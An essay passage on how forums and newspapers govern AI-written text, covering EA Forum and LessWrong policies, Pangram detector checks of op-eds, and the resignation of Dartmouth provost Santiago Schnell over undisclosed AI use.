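The EA Forum's first policy, in force by May 2026, required authors to say at the top of a post if a model had written large parts of it, and relied on them to be honest. The moderators called this the "liberal" option. They didn't want to ban AI text, because it helps some writers get their ideas across and some readers don't mind it. They also didn't want to leave everything to votes, because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained no ideas, or only a couple of bullet points' worth surrounded by repetition.

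A commenter named Austin objected that an essay's first line should draw readers in, and proposed putting the disclosure after the introduction or at the end. A moderator replied that disclosure is for readers, who might otherwise get halfway through a post before learning that a model wrote it. Austin also wanted to know when a model had written a post, but he thought the warning was scaring people into announcing every use of AI, including copyediting.

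In the second version of the policy, published on July 3, the EA Forum's moderators also reported that people who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, were writing unnecessary disclosures (EA Forum, 2026). The other problem was low-effort AI posts whose authors claimed to have edited and endorsed them. The moderators had been using the detector Pangram to settle doubtful cases and found it "remarkably accurate."

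They therefore dropped the disclosure requirement and let Pangram assign the labels. A post gets no label or one of three: "Partly AI-written," "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written." They use broad bands to avoid relying on precise scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can save a draft to see its label, and can ask the moderators to change a label they think is wrong.

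Heavy users of AI can therefore no longer avoid the trust penalty just by keeping quiet, although they can still disguise the text.

The table below shows how the rules apply to the five ways of making her post. The 2025 column applies if she is an established user, and the EA Forum entries are guesses because the label depends on the score.

| Method | LessWrong, 2025 | LessWrong, from March 2026 | EA Forum, from July 2026 |
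|---|---|---|---|
| A: types, spell-checks | Allowed | No block | No label |
| B: dictates, model tidies | Probably allowed if she checks it | No block if the edits are light | Probably no label |
| C: writes, model rewrites | Allowed if she spends 16 minutes, adds value, vouches for it and avoids AI style | Block if the rewrite is substantial | Anything from no label to "~Entirely AI Written" |
| D: ten points, model expands, she edits | Same conditions as C | Block | Probably "Mostly" or "~Entirely," unless she edits heavily |
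| E: one-line prompt, pastes | Only in a labeled collapsible section | Block | "~Entirely AI Written" |

The EA Forum's moderators also distinguish between good and bad uses of D. They discourage sending bullet points to a model and posting the result unedited. Their example of this ends, "The post is bad." They would move that post to the user's personal blog, where fewer people would see it. They recommend using a model to help turn a spoken jumble of thoughts into bullet points, then an essay, then bullet points again. That example ends, "It turns out good." Both posts might get the same label. The moderators are judging the quality of the posts, and they leave readers to decide how much the wording matters.

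### What newspapers allow

Newspapers have set quite different limits on AI use. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026), an article for the news site Semafor, describes several of their rules. *The New York Times* prohibits AI in "developing and drafting guest essays." This is stricter than LessWrong's rule, which lets people develop an argument with a model as long as they write it up themselves. *The Washington Post* makes guest writers confirm that their text was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software." Read literally, this would exclude even method A, because a spell-checker is editing software.

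*Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that *The Wall Street Journal* lets guest writers use AI without disclosing it. Its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, set out the paper's standard after a column by Stanley Druckenmiller caused a stir. He asks whether a piece reflects the author's original argument, and whether the author has "the standing and credibility to make it." By that standard, an author must originate the argument and be worth hearing from, but need not write the sentences. The *Journal* would therefore accept the woman's method, though it might decide that she lacks the standing to make her argument.

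Few American newspapers seem to agree with Gigot. The journalism site Nieman Lab asked 24 of them, and none of the editors who replied would accept AI-written op-eds (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*). Editors who would accept them may have been less willing to answer.

The bans don't keep AI text out. Semafor ran a month of guest pieces from the *Times*, the *Post* and the *Journal*, 310 in all, through the AI detector Pangram. It rated 10 of them at least 80 percent AI and another 40 partly AI, for a total of 50 (16 percent). At least 29 of the 50 appeared in papers that forbid the practice, 17 in the *Post* and at least 12 in the *Times*. Semafor doesn't say how many guest pieces each paper ran, so these counts can't show whether a ban reduces AI use. Some of the 40 may also be mistakes, because detectors are less accurate when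 they label a text as mixed.

Newspapers rarely tell readers when they use AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) reports only five disclosures in an audit of 100 articles that a detector had flagged for AI use. It also reports that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written news to contain made-up claims. If that holds for opinion pieces, editors have a reason to care about AI drafting even when they are sure the argument is the named writer's own.

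### Santiago Schnell's column

One of the pieces that Semafor's check flagged led to a resignation. On August 9, 2026, the *Post* published a column about AI cheating by Santiago Schnell, a mathematical biologist and then provost (chief academic officer) of Dartmouth College. He urged universities to offer degrees that separate what students can do on their own from what they can do with AI. Pangram rated the column 100 percent AI-written.

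Schnell told Albergotti that he had written the essay from his own thinking, then used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" and check the grammar. He added that the *Post* had edited it several times. He also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him.

The student newspaper, The Dartmouth, then ran more of Schnell's work through Pangram for *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026). The detector rated his nine professional articles from 2026, including two mathematics papers, 96 percent AI-written overall. But it rated his writing from before ChatGPT's release as human, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026). He wasn't a native English speaker then either, so bias against second-language writers can't easily explain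 the change.

In *Dartmouth Provost’s “AI Dependency” Sparks Backlash*, Palmer (2026) reports that Schnell defended himself to the students by calling language models "assistive tools" that do not identify the problem, design the research, or "substitute for my research, intellectual judgment or authorship." Schnell also disputed the 100 percent rating of his column.

Pangram rated his email to the student journalists as AI-written too. He said he had worked out the substance, written a draft, accepted several of an AI tool's suggestions, including reworded sentences, and read the result before sending it. He called himself "fully responsible for any text under my signature." The process he describes is method C. He claims to be the originator and guarantor of his texts, but not to have chosen every word.

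Many students and faculty weren't satisfied. Dartmouth's honor code requires students to acknowledge any generative AI they use in coursework. Some people on campus wanted the college to fire its provost for doing what it punishes students for. On September 25 the college's president, Sian Leah Beilock, appointed a committee to investigate.

### What the committee found

The five committee members delivered Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) on October 27. They compared publishers' rules with Schnell's correspondence and with logs of his conversations with Claude on his Dartmouth account. The report states that they didn't use Pangram or any other AI tool to judge his writing. Conversation logs are much better evidence than a detector's score because they record what a person asked for.

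The clearest example is a paper on chemical kinetics that Schnell published as sole author in *ChemSystemsChem* in September 2026. After reviewers asked for major revisions, he used Claude to edit the manuscript substantially, fix errors in computer code and generate figures. In one message he gave Claude the paper's files and told it to make the corrections, and in another he asked whether it could find any scientific problem that should stop him from submitting. He also had ChatGPT write a version of a response and asked Claude to check it.

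The journal required authors to disclose AI use of this kind, and Schnell disclosed nothing. He told Beilock that he had relied on author instructions from before 2025 and hadn't checked the new ones. He said that the new rules covered only using AI to develop, translate or substantively edit a paper, and that he had done none of these, although disclosure "would have been the best approach." The committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. On October 6 Schnell wrote to the journal that he had used ChatGPT for language, code and consistency checks, but he didn't mention Claude.

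The committee's other example is the column in the *Post*. The committee found that he had failed to disclose his use of AI, which clearly violated the newspaper's stated policy. It also concluded that he "was not forthcoming about his AI use" and fell short of Dartmouth's ethics code, its honor principle and its medical school's policy on professionalism.

The committee acknowledged that its investigation had limits. Schnell had published at least 30 pieces since joining Dartmouth in July 2025, and the members had about a month. They looked at work he had written as sole or lead author where the publisher had a rule on AI, records showed that he had used it, and his disclosure was missing or incomplete. The committee was therefore selecting likely violations, so its two examples don't show how he wrote the rest. He handed over his college laptop but not the logs from his personal AI accounts,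 and he didn't meet the committee at the time it requested or suggest another. The members weren't conducting a disciplinary hearing and recommended no punishment.

Schnell resigned on October 28, less than two weeks before faculty leaders were due to hold a no-confidence vote, according to *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (Palmer, 2026). In Dartmouth College's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026), Beilock wrote that leaving was Schnell's decision. Schnell referred reporters' questions to his attorneys.

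### Authorship, disclosure and candor

Beilock had asked the committee how Schnell used AI, whether he was honest about it, whether he met publishers' requirements, and whether he broke Dartmouth's rules. She didn't ask whether he was the author of his work, and the committee didn't dispute that he was. The report calls the paper and the column "independently authored," though this probably means only that he had no coauthors.

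The finding that Schnell used AI to "meaningfully alter his writing" bears most directly on authorship. It concerns who composed the text and implies that he had writing of his own to alter. The findings about the journal and the *Post* concern disclosure, and the finding that he wasn't forthcoming concerns candor. All of these findings could be true even if Schnell was right that AI didn't replace his authorship, in the sense that the ideas were his and he took responsibility for them.

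The logs raise another doubt about that claim. Peer review tests whether an author can defend a paper, and a scientist who has models make the corrections and draft a response gives less evidence that he can. But Schnell told Claude to list its changes so that he could look at them, as a careful supervisor would, though the messages don't show how closely he looked.

### Albergotti's defense and Warner's criticism

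Albergotti, whose article started the affair, regretted how it ended. Two days after the resignation, he wrote in an editorial that Palmer quotes that he had hoped for "smart questions, not a shame-and-blame witch hunt." He expects people to wonder, years from now, why they were so outraged by the use of such an obviously useful tool.

Hendershott (2026), in *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic*, also defends Schnell, arguing that refining expression is very different from outsourcing thought. Hendershott says the college promoted AI for years and then scapegoated its provost for using it as an editor.

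Both answer people who object to AI drafting itself better than they answer the committee. A journal can still want to know about a useful tool, and Schnell could have used it and said so. The *Post* doesn't accept Hendershott's distinction, since it forbids manipulating a text with AI as well as creating one. And Claude did more than refine expression in the chemistry paper, where it also worked on the code and the figures.

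Schnell's defenders have a stronger case that people judged him too harshly. He would have broken no newspaper rule if he had sent the same column to the *Journal*. In a 2026 survey that Palmer cites, 65 percent of chief academic officers said they used AI to draft messages to faculty, staff or students. A message to staff doesn't carry the same expectations as a signed column or a research paper, but the figure suggests that drafting with AI is ordinary among provosts.

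The columnist and writing teacher John Warner argued the opposite a month before the committee reported. In *AI for Me, but Not for Thee*, Warner (2026) accepts that Schnell is responsible for any text he signs, but objects that "he didn't write that text." He thinks Schnell at best replaced writing with "AI-assisted text generation" and, given the scores of 100 percent, may have gone further toward automating it completely.

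Warner is right to distinguish the person who vouches for a text from the person who writes it. His inference from the scores is weaker, because they are also consistent with Schnell's account of how his own drafts were rewritten. Warner himself notes that small changes to a text can move Pangram's result from one extreme to the other.

He also thought Schnell might have a good defense, because Beilock had just published an essay titled "Why I Want More AI at Dartmouth." Schnell left anyway, which suggests that his use of AI wasn't why he lost the president's support. In announcing the resignation, Beilock wrote that leaders must model the "transparency and human judgment" they expect from students and scholars.

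### Cases without logs

In the dispute over Zvezdelina Stankova's opinion piece, readers had only a detector's score and her own account as evidence. Nicholas Polson admitted his use of AI, so his critics could argue about disclosure and the quality of his papers rather than whether he had used it.

On November 25, 2026, the *Times* published an opinion piece by Jonathan Alpert, a psychotherapist, who argued against cutting off relatives over politics. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* that Pangram rated more than 70 percent of the piece as AI-generated and gave several of his other recent articles scores above 90 percent. Alpert said that he hadn't used AI for any of these pieces and was fully aware of the paper's ban.

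He also said that the essay went through several rounds of careful revision with *Times* editors. The *Times* may therefore have earlier versions, which would show what its editors changed but not how he wrote the version he submitted.
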